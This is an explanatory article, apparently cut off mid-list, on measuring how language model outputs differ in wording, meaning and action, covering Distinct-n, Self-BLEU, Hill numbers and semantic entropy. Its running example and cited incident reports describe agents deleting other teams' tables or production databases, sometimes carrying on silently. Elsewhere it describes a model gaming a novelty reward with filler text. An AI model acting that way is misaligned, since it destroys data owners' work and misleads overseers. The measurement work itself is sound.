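# Measuring how much a language model's outputs differ in meaning and in action

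## Deciding what counts as a difference: wording, meaning or action

The output diversity of a language model is the degree to which its answers to a request differ. Researchers measure it to judge a model's creative range and to detect when a model is guessing. Models now operate software as well as write text, and a company may run thousands of copies (instances) of one model at once, so researchers also want to forecast whether a mistake by one copy will turn up in others. Copies share their weights (the numbers that training fixed) but may receive different inputs. A copy's context is everything it receives before it acts: instructions, task, tools and the state of its environment. A run is one sampled answer, or one complete attempt at a task, in a given context.

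Two runs of a model can differ in every sentence and still do the same thing to a customer's database, or differ by one word and do opposite things. Any measure of diversity therefore depends on which differences it counts, and that choice usually matters more than the choice of formula.

### How copies of one model come to differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the procedure with a toy customer-support agent. The model reads the context and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

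p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A program called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the context. The model then scores the vocabulary again.

The toy agent has four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives Hydari and Iqbal's probabilities at three temperatures. The last column adds the chance that two copies drawing independently pick the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

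| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Two copies pick the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

Temperature changes how often the decoder picks a token other than the most probable one, but it doesn't change the tokens' ranking. Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping either the k most probable (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total (top-p).

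Once two copies draw different tokens, their contexts differ, and everything they write afterwards can diverge. In a chat, the difference may be a synonym. An agent is a model in a loop that calls tools, reads the results and acts again, so some of its text is a command. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two runs whose database queries look almost alike but return different records, because one asks for the status "active" and the other for "active" or "pending".

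A temperature of zero usually makes the decoder take the top-scoring token every time, which removes the random draw, but repeated runs of the same prompt can still differ. Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, these rounding differences can change which one the decoder takes. The same prompt can then yield one text when the server handles it alone and another when it shares a batch, a problem that *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) addresses. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which holds that varying server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give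 inconsistent output.

Copies in ordinary use also differ because they seldom get the same context. One may read a database before an update and another after it, or they may retrieve different documents. In the simulations of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), where models converse with each other, separate runs still differed in meaning at temperature zero because each run had its own starting conditions. For two of the models, runs differed more at temperature zero than at some higher temperatures.

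The temperature setting is a poor guide to how much a model's decisions vary. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) raised the temperature on six open models of roughly 7 billion parameters while the models continued short stories. Vocabulary grew more varied, but variety of meaning showed no consistent trend, even though people use temperature to control both. Those are small, old models on a single creative task, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

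### One agent, ten runs

Suppose a company tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent finds a large database table that belongs to another team. Ten runs start from this exact context, and no two replies are worded the same.

Grouping the replies by meaning gives four kinds. In four runs the agent deletes the table at once. In two it deletes the table and tells the team afterwards. In three it asks the owner first, and in one it moves the table to an archive the owner can restore it from. Grouping by consequence gives three kinds (six deletions, three questions and one archive), because the table is gone whether or not the agent reports deleting it. Grouping by harm gives two, with six harmful runs and four harmless ones, so the harm rate, the share of runs that are harmful, is 0.6.

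The numbers are invented, but the situation is fairly ordinary. The experiment in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) includes a task called "free-space pressure" in which the disk is 95% full. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes an account by Jer Crane, the founder of the software firm PocketOS, who says a coding agent deleted the firm's production database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider in April 2026. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 207 reported incidents and exploits, 42% of which involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, so the distinction between silent and reported deletion resembles one found in real incidents.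 These reports cannot give a harm rate, since nobody counted the runs that went well.

### Three numbers for the same ten runs

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about the group that the next run will fall into. If p(i) is the share of runs in group i, then

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

and the unit is the bit. At the level of consequence the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.30 bits (the terms are rounded). A single group gives zero.

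Entropy in bits is hard to interpret, a problem ecologists met when counting species. A forest with N equally common species should have a diversity of N, but its entropy is log N. Jost pointed out in 2006 that exponentiating the entropy gives N back, an argument that *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) repeats. The result is called the effective number, which is the number of equally common groups that would give the same entropy as the observed ones. For an entropy of H bits it is 2 to the power H, so 1.30 bits becomes about 2.5 groups. Effective numbers are also easy to compare. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies them to the claims that language models make, and there a model with double the score is effectively twice as diverse.

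Agreement probability is the chance that two runs drawn at random fall in the same group. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) notes that ecologists call this quantity Simpson's index and economists use it to measure how concentrated a market is. Ten runs form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The six deletions give 15 agreeing pairs, the three questions give 3 and the single archive gives none, so 18 of the 45 pairs agree, or 0.40. Squaring each group's share of the runs and adding the results would give 0.46, because that method also pairs each run with itself. The gap shrinks as the number of runs grows.

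| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Agreeing pairs of 45 | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | ten groups of 1 | 3.32 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 | 3.6 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Consequence | 6, 3, 1 | 1.30 | 2.5 | 18 | 0.40 |
| Harm | 6, 4 | 0.97 | 2.0 | 21 | 0.47 |

### The grouping decides the result

The agent is the same in every row, but an analyst could report that no two runs match or that nearly half of all pairs agree, depending on whether they use the top row or the bottom one.

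Changing the formula affects the effective number much less than changing the grouping, which moves it between 2 and 10. The effective number belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare groups. For the grouping by meaning, counting the groups gives 4, the entropy version gives 3.6, and the version that gives more weight to common groups (one divided by the sum of squared shares) gives 3.3.

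Merging groups removes exactly the uncertainty within the merged group. Silent and reported deletions split 4 to 2, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. Deletions make up 0.6 of the runs, so merging the two kinds removes 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.55 bits and lowers the total from 1.85 to 1.30. Whether those 0.55 bits are information or noise depends on whether anyone cares if a deletion was reported.

The formula cannot settle that, because Hill numbers treat any two groups as completely dissimilar. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proposes measures that address this limitation by taking similarity into account. Under the plain entropy formula, "delete" differs from "delete, then tell" as much as it differs from "ask". The score in the wording row also depends only on the number of runs when no replies repeat. Ten such replies always score 3.32 bits, and a hundred would score 6.64. Word-overlap scores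 reduce this problem by giving partial credit for shared phrases, but they still measure only wording.

A current dispute depends on this choice. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and concluded that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and twelve topics. One clustering method found between 22 and 41 groups per topic, another between 6 and 17, and a third between 4 and 23. The team then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The same formula, applied to largely the same texts, gave an effective number of 6.23 when they counted every comparison in every answer, and 1.86 when they counted only the 617 answers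 that gave a single metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers are concentrated, since a river appears in 80.5% of them. They make a good case that "two clusters" misdescribes one dominant idea with a long tail of rare ones. The effective number alone would not have revealed that tail, so one also has to look at each metaphor's share.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) gives the example of "Man bites dog", which resembles "Dog bites man" in syntax and the Spanish for "he's crazy" in meaning. No single way of comparing sentences captures both resemblances, so the analyst has to state which one they are using and should choose it to suit the purpose of the measurement.

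To measure creative range, outputs should be grouped by idea, and what counts as an idea depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight categories, each with its own notion of a meaningful difference. A model can usefully vary its answer when asked to name one Spanish-speaking country, but it should always give the same answer when asked for the largest. For a mathematics problem, the method may change but the answer should stay the same, and for a riddle, the creative elements should change.

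To detect uncertainty, we should group outputs by the answer they give. If a model phrases the same date in ten ways, it has settled on that date, and only different dates suggest that it is guessing. In the disk example, grouping by meaning separates the answers, and the resulting 3.6 effective groups show that the model has no settled policy towards other people's tables.

Forecasting harm requires grouping runs by what happened, regardless of what the agent wrote about it, and someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful. Suppose the company keeps good backups, so that a prompt report lets the owner restore the table within minutes. The two reported deletions might then count as harmless, leaving four harmful runs and six harmless ones. The harm rate drops from 0.6 to 0.4, but the entropy stays at 0.97 bits, the effective number at 2.0 and the agreement probability at 0.47,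 because these measures depend only on the sizes of the groups. A diversity score therefore can't replace a harm rate, even when the grouping is right. For example, an agent that always deletes the table and one that never does both have an entropy of zero bits.

### Variety within a context, across contexts and between models

The ten runs all started from one context, so the differences between them are differences in how the model responds to the same input. If the runs had come from ten different servers, six deletions could also have reflected differences between the servers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two sources of variation for benchmark scores by splitting total variance into prediction variance (different answers to one fixed question) and data variance (differences between questions).

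If a deletion scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an overall harm rate of 0.6 fixes the total variance at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the agent has the same 0.6 chance of deleting on every server, all of the 0.24 is prediction variance. If instead some feature of 60% of the servers makes the agent delete every time, and it never deletes on the other 40%, all of the 0.24 is data variance. A test with one run per server cannot distinguish these cases. But the recurrence probability, which is the chance that a second copy does the harmful thing in a context where a first copy did it, is 0.6 in the first case and 1 in the second.

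Changing the context can greatly change what a model writes. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for short love stories about a nurse and collected 201 in each of several conditions. Three model judges scored the stories from 0 to 1 for featuring a same-sex couple. The average score was 0.000 for the bare request and 0.199 when the story had to begin with a nurse and "his partner" at the altar, although that opening did not give the partner's sex. Someone who sampled only the bare request, even many times, would have concluded that the model never writes such stories.

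Many published diversity scores compare outputs from different inputs. Guo and colleagues, for example, took one output for each of thousands of inputs. They call this across-input diversity, and distinguish it from per-input diversity, which compares many outputs from one input. Across-input scores suit a study of a model's general style, but they do not show whether two copies of the model would do the same thing given the same input.

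Pooled outputs from several models can vary within each model and between models. *Artificial Hivemind* distinguishes intra-model repetition, where one model keeps giving similar answers, from inter-model homogeneity, where different models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow terms from ecology: alpha is the average diversity within a model, beta is the diversity among models and gamma is the diversity of the whole pool. Gamma can mislead anyone who runs only one of the models. If one model always deletes the table and another always asks, a pool with equal numbers of runs from each has an effective number of 2, though each model alone has an effective number of 1. The time metaphors are a milder case, because the 5 of 15 models that answered with menus produced most of the long tail of rare comparisons. A company that deploys thousands of copies of one model gets only the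 diversity within that model, so the pool's diversity does not protect it.

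## Scoring variety of wording, and where it misleads

A lexical diversity score measures the variety of words, or sequences of words, in a set of outputs. Most need only the text and some counting, so people usually compute them first. They are good at finding repetition but are poor evidence about whether two runs of a model made the same decision.

### How the scores work

Token entropy applies the entropy formula from the disk example to the probabilities of the model's next token. For the toy customer-support agent, it is 0.69 bits at a temperature of 0.5, 1.39 bits at 1 and 1.79 bits at 2. Averaging it over every position in a reply measures how unpredictable the next token was at each step. This requires the model's probabilities, which not every provider releases. Analysts with only the finished texts can instead compute the entropy of the word sequences in them, which is high when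 many sequences occur about equally often.

Token entropy ignores what the competing tokens mean. If a model is equally likely to continue "I have" with "deleted" or "removed", the entropy at that position is one bit. It is also one bit if the model is equally likely to continue "I will" with "delete" or "keep", even though that choice determines whether the model deletes the table.

Distinct-n pools all the outputs and divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of n-grams. A score of 1 means no n-gram repeats. Two identical replies score at most 0.5, and four identical replies at most 0.25.

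Long texts reuse common words, so Distinct-n falls as outputs get longer. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is meant to correct for this. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the formula as

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T))

where U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items that T random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average. Take a vocabulary of 100 words. A 50-word text with 30 different words has a Distinct-1 of 0.60, and a 200-word text with 66 different words has only 0.33. Random draws would give 39.5 and 86.6 different words, so both texts have an EAD of 0.76.

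The correction is much weaker with a realistic vocabulary. A thousand random draws from 100,000 tokens would give about 995 different tokens, so EAD and Distinct-n barely differ for short replies. Real writers also repeat common words far more than random draws would, so some effect of length probably remains.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation metric that scores a translation by the share of its n-grams that also occur in human translations. Self-BLEU instead compares each output with the others in the set and averages the results. A high value means the outputs repeat one another's wording, so subtracting it from 1 gives a diversity score.

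These scores help find templates and canned responses, which readers notice easily in a few documents but struggle to see across thousands. Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, released an open-source tool for this purpose. They found that fast compression programs capture much the same information as slow n-gram comparisons. They recommend reporting the compression ratio, the repetition of long n-grams and Self-BLEU together, because the three correlate only weakly.

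### A paraphrase and a negation

The table scores three pairs of invented replies from the disk-cleaning agent. The Self-BLEU column uses single words and bigrams (2-grams).

| Replies | Decisions | Distinct-2 | 1 − Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I deleted the old table" / "That table is gone now" | same | 8/8 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "I will delete the table now" / "I will not delete the table now" | opposite | 7/11 = 0.64 | 0.24 |
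| "I will delete the table now", twice | same | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0 |

The paraphrases get the highest possible score because they share no bigrams. The negated pair has 11 bigrams in total, five in one reply and six in the other. Four appear in both replies ("I will", "delete the", "the table" and "table now"), so there are 7 distinct bigrams out of 11. Both scores therefore rank the opposite decisions as less varied than the paraphrases.

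The negation error gets worse as replies get longer. Suppose one reply has 40 words, the other is the same except for a "not" added in the middle, and no bigram repeats within either reply. Distinct-2 is then 41/79, or 0.52, compared with 0.50 for exact duplicates.

Paraphrases of one choice are easy to find in real output. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints four replies from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to a request for a random animal. All four name the quokka. One reply is just the word, and the others are sentences such as "The random animal I picked is... Quokka!" The replies contain 20 bigrams, 16 of them distinct when capitals and punctuation are ignored. Their Distinct-2 is therefore 0.80, but grouping them by animal gives an effective number of 1.

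The experiments below concern the paraphrase error. None of them tests negation, so they do not show how often nearly identical wording expresses opposite decisions.

### Wording scores against judgements of diversity

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve diversity scores on sets of four sentences. Three models wrote sentences that had to combine given concepts, such as "walk", "dog" and "park", in a plausible way. The researchers made some sets less diverse by including paraphrases, and lowered the quality of others by asking for nonsense or shuffling the words. GPT-4o rated every set from 1 to 5, five times. The researchers counted a score as accurate on a pair of sets if it ranked them in the same order as GPT-4o's average ratings did.

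On the sets that GPT-4-turbo wrote, Self-BLEU with n-grams of up to three words was accurate 48.4% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Distinct-4 reached 64.0%, and the best score based on embeddings (vectors that represent the texts) reached 80.7%. Shuffling the words in each sentence raised the Self-BLEU diversity score from 79.5 to 96.8 out of 100 and Distinct-4 from 93.0 to 99.9, because shuffled sentences rarely share a sequence of words. Some scores changed little when three of the four sentences were paraphrases with the same meaning. Distinct-4 fell only from 93.0 to 89.9, and bigram entropy rose slightly, from 9.52 to 9.66.

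Self-BLEU's overall accuracy was close to chance, but it was accurate on 73.5% of fluent pairs and only 27.6% of spoiled ones, perhaps partly because the instructions told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. Distinct-4 was accurate on 61.7% of fluent pairs and 65.9% of spoiled ones. The human check covered only fluent sets. Five annotators agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 80.6% of 70 pairs, though they agreed only moderately with each other. Today's agents seldom write scrambled sentences, so the results for fluent text matter more here. On fluent pairs, Self-BLEU trailed the best embedding score by about seven percentage points.

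### Training a model to vary its wording

Li and colleagues tested whether rewarding a model for new phrases also produces new ideas, as it should if variety of wording went along with variety of substance. They did this while developing Darling, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight replies to a prompt, and training makes the replies with the highest rewards more likely. Darling calculates each reply's reward by multiplying a quality score by a diversity score. The diversity score rises with the number of other replies that a classifier judges not equivalent to that reply.

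In an ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method), the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 user prompts, rewarding each reply for the share of its 4-grams that appeared in none of the other replies. The last column below comes from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts substantively different answers.

| Reward | Distinct-4 (%) | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 93.9 | 5.28 |
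| Quality only | 94.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × new 4-grams | 95.6 | 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier (Darling) | 96.0 | 5.49 |

Training for quality alone cut the number of different answers by more than half, but Distinct-4 went up slightly. The 4-gram reward raised Distinct-4 further, yet the model still gave fewer different answers than before any training. Darling raised Distinct-4 more than the 4-gram reward did.

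Darling has an advantage in the last column because its classifier and NoveltyBench's were trained on the same human annotations. This overlap does not affect the comparison between the untrained model and the model trained with the 4-gram reward. That comparison is the clearest evidence in the table that variety of wording and variety of substance can change in opposite directions.

The 4-gram reward did worse in mathematics. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, a single attempt solved a competition problem 22.5% of the time on average with the 4-gram reward, 23.4% with the quality reward alone and 26.9% with Darling. They report that the model often gamed the 4-gram reward by writing in a different language or by adding reflections on the problem's difficulty. In the example they print, the model gives its final answer and then adds comments on what it learned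 and how hard the question was. Such additions supply new 4-grams without changing the solution. A rise in Distinct-n is therefore weak evidence of more ideas when the model was trained to raise it.

### Wording and meaning after post-training

A model's outputs can also become more varied in wording and less varied in meaning even if training rewards neither change. Karouzos and colleagues looked for this in post-training, the stages that turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Each version generated 16 outputs per prompt at the same temperature. They compared EAD with the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, their measure of variety in meaning.

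The embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks between the base model and the finished Think model, which reasons before it answers, but EAD rose on ten of them and fell on five. The table shows two tasks where EAD rose and two where it fell.

| Task | EAD, base → Think | Embedding distance, base → Think |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.20 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.24 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.09 |
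| News summaries (XSum) | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.09 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.05 |

The opposite also happened during the last stage of the Think model's training, which used reinforcement learning. EAD fell on nearly all tasks, while the embedding distance rose modestly on most.

EAD alone would not have shown at which training stages the models lost variety. The Think model lost 62% of the base model's embedding distance in supervised fine-tuning, when it learned to imitate answers from two other models. The Instruct model, which answers directly and learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The two models ended with 38% and 34% of the original distance. The variety generally did not return when the Think model skipped its reasoning, which suggests that the loss is in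 the weights.

Repetition within individual outputs may explain part of the gap between the scores, because EAD pools the n-grams of all 16 outputs and so falls when a single output repeats itself. The base model's stories differ widely in meaning but have an EAD of only 0.23, so each story may well have repeated its own wording. An assistant that stopped repeating itself within each story would have a higher EAD even if its stories varied no more from one run to the next.

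Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to score how far outputs contradict each other, and on the contested topics this score fell only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.04. Values above 1 mean that contradiction outweighs agreement, so the Think model's replies may still have taken different sides. Some of the lost variety consisted of incorrect outputs. When the team compared only correct outputs, less than a tenth of the drop remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

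### When counting words is enough

Wording scores are still useful because they take little compute and are reproducible. Anyone with the same texts and the same rule for splitting them into words will get the same Distinct-2. Model judges are less dependable. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the set shown second 87.0% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They had to switch to rating each set separately and averaging five ratings. The classifier behind Darling matched human judgements of equivalence 78% of the time.

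Counting words is enough when repeated wording is itself the problem, as with templates, or when the format leaves little room for paraphrase. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times when asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet. Distinct-1 is 0.25, the lowest possible value for four one-word replies, and correctly indicates a single choice. An analyst can limit paraphrase by making the model pick one word from a fixed list.

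For fluent free text, the accuracy of a wording score depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found Self-BLEU about as accurate as the best embedding score (77.3% against 77.4%) when models had to explain why a statement made no sense, but less accurate (59.7% against 67.8%) when models had to describe how two concepts relate. It is therefore worth checking a wording score against human judgements on a sample of the task before relying on it.

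When two copies of an agent issue exactly the same command in the same environment, they have almost certainly made the same decision. But we can't tell from different wording whether their decisions differ, and the final reports of two agents almost never match word for word.

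## Grouping answers by meaning and computing semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of a set of answers after a person or a program has grouped them by meaning. For the ten runs of the disk agent, which fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 1.85 bits. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar automated the grouping in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

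Both teams wanted to detect made-up answers. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, meaning false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which isn't. Someone who sees only one answer can't tell that the model's answers vary, but ten answers to the same question would probably show it.

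### From ten answers to one number

The program starts by sampling several answers to the same question, changing only the random draws. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1.

The program then tests pairs of answers for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. The program attaches the question to both answers because an answer such as "Paris" states nothing on its own. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris". A classifier labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the program then swaps the two answers and repeats the test. This avoids the negation error of the wording scores, because "I will delete the table now" and "I will not delete the table now" contradict each other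 however many words they share.

The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and either adds it to a matching cluster or starts a new one. Ten answers that all agree need 9 comparisons, and ten that all differ need 45.

The last step is to give each cluster a probability and take the entropy. The probability of an answer s to a question x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of a cluster c is the sum over the answers in it:

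p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), for all s in c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log₂ p(c | x)

Most papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits.

Kuhn and colleagues work through the question about France with invented probabilities. The model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If all three count as different, the entropy is 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.33 = 1.36 bits. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with a combined probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

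Real models can phrase an answer in countless ways, and a sample contains only some of them, so the cluster probabilities add up to less than 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide each cluster's probability by the total. They also use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities instead of their product. With the product, every extra token would lower an answer's probability, and a long sentence would carry less weight than a short one with the same meaning. They acknowledge that this length correction has little theoretical justification.

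The count-based version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses each cluster's share of the sample:

p(c | x) ≈ (answers in c) / (answers sampled)

Suppose ten answers to the question about France include five of "Paris", three of "It's Paris" and two of "London". Grouped by meaning, 0.8 of the answers say Paris and 0.2 say London, so the count-based semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. The probability-weighted version still gives 0.47 bits, because it uses the model's own probabilities for the three answers. The count-based version uses only the text, so it works with models whose providers withhold probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

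Kuhn and colleagues originally estimated semantic entropy by averaging −log p(c) over the clusters found, which is less suitable because it gives a rare cluster as much weight as a common one. For Paris and London, this gives (0.15 + 3.32) / 2 = 1.74 bits, far above the true entropy of 0.47 bits. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticises the original definition for lacking proper theoretical grounding, and derives semantic entropy from the established theory of uncertainty in classifiers.

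### How well the score predicts wrong answers

The usual test of an uncertainty score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the entropy of the wording, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Another method, which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true, scored 0.698.

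Just counting the clusters works fairly well. When the model that Kuhn and colleagues tested answered a trivia question ten times, its answers fell into an average of 3.9 clusters when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy had 0.83. The models in both studies are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the score would work on current models.

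### Choosing what counts as the same answer

Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment with DeBERTa, a classifier much smaller than the models that wrote the answers. On 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two datasets, it was right about 93% of the time for trivia and 95% for questions about a supplied passage. The grouping was least reliable at a temperature of 1.5, where the answers varied most. The classifier's accuracy fell to 61% because many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage.

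Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether sentence-length answers had the same meaning, because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. For short answers about people, they preferred DeBERTa with a looser rule, which counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

The choice of rule can change the result. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three answers they print, one gives only the year, 1998, and two give the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the strict rule makes two clusters and the count-based entropy is 0.92 bits. The looser rule would make one cluster, with an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues consider the high score a mistake here, since the exact day probably didn't matter.

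In the disk example, "I deleted the table and told the team" entails "I deleted the table", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. The strict rule therefore puts reported and unreported deletions in separate groups, while the looser rule merges them and gives the same result as grouping by consequence.

The looser rule also makes the result depend on the order of the answers. For example, the answers might be "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and all three answers form one cluster. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" contradicts it and starts a second cluster. The entropy is zero in the first case and 0.92 bits in the second. Even the strict rule can depend on order when the classifier makes errors, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge, though they noticed no problem in practice. An analyst can check for this by shuffling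 the answers and clustering them again.

Some newer scores replace yes-or-no clusters with degrees of similarity. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, review several of them and conclude that they improve detection but are sensitive to the choice of similarity function.

### Answers that make many claims

Two biographies that differ in a single date do not entail each other, so under the strict rule nearly every long answer would form its own cluster, even if the answers agreed on almost everything. Sampling each sentence again does not solve this, because the model may write about the person's family in one run and their career in the next.

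Farquhar and colleagues instead broke the text into claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and extracted 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The team computed the count-based entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions.

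This predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it took 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set. The team reports that most errors came from questions that were not well targeted.

The procedure also sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". This makes sense for factual questions, but in a study of harmful requests, a similar rule would give the highest possible uncertainty to a model that reliably declines. An analyst who adapts the method for such a study should leave the rule out.

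### Why a small sample understates entropy

The count-based formula underestimates entropy on average, and the error is largest for small samples. Suppose a model answers Paris 90% of the time and London 10% of the time. Two sampled answers agree with probability 0.82, which gives an estimate of zero bits, and differ with probability 0.18, which gives an estimate of one bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.18 bits, while the true entropy is 0.47 bits. The table extends the calculation to larger samples and to a model with four equally common answers.

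| Answers sampled | Average estimate, 90/10 split (bits) | Chance that all answers agree, 90/10 split | Average estimate, four equal clusters (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 82% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 59% | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 35% | 1.75 |
| True value | 0.47 | – | 2.00 |

A small sample tends to give too low an estimate of semantic entropy, partly because it misses some meanings altogether. Errors in each meaning's share of the sample also don't cancel out. Suppose London's true share is 0.1. If its share of the sample is 0, the estimate is 0.47 bits too low, but if its share is 0.2, the estimate is only 0.25 bits too high.

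A model sampled twenty times will tend to look more varied than an identical model sampled five times, so analysts should compare entropies only between samples of the same size. Kuhn and colleagues found no significant improvement in detecting wrong answers beyond ten samples, but detection only requires ranking questions by uncertainty. Measuring the entropy itself can take more samples, especially when rare answers matter.

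Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian statistics to get more out of a small sample. Their estimator does not treat the observed shares as the true ones. It considers every set of shares that could have produced the sample, weights each set by its plausibility and averages their entropies. Suppose there are K possible meanings. Each starts with a small count α, and every sampled answer adds 1 to the count of its meaning. The average entropy, in nats, is then

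E[h] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + c(j)) / (Kα + N)] × ψ(α + c(j) + 1)

where N is the number of answers, c(j) is the number with meaning j, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large values. With two possible meanings and α set to 1, two matching answers give 0.66 bits, while the count-based formula gives zero. After ten matching answers the estimate falls to 0.36 bits. The correction depends on the starting assumptions, and it overstates the entropy of a model that really does always give the same answer.

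The full method adds three things to this formula:

- The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so the estimator learns which numbers are likely from 200 other questions in the same dataset.
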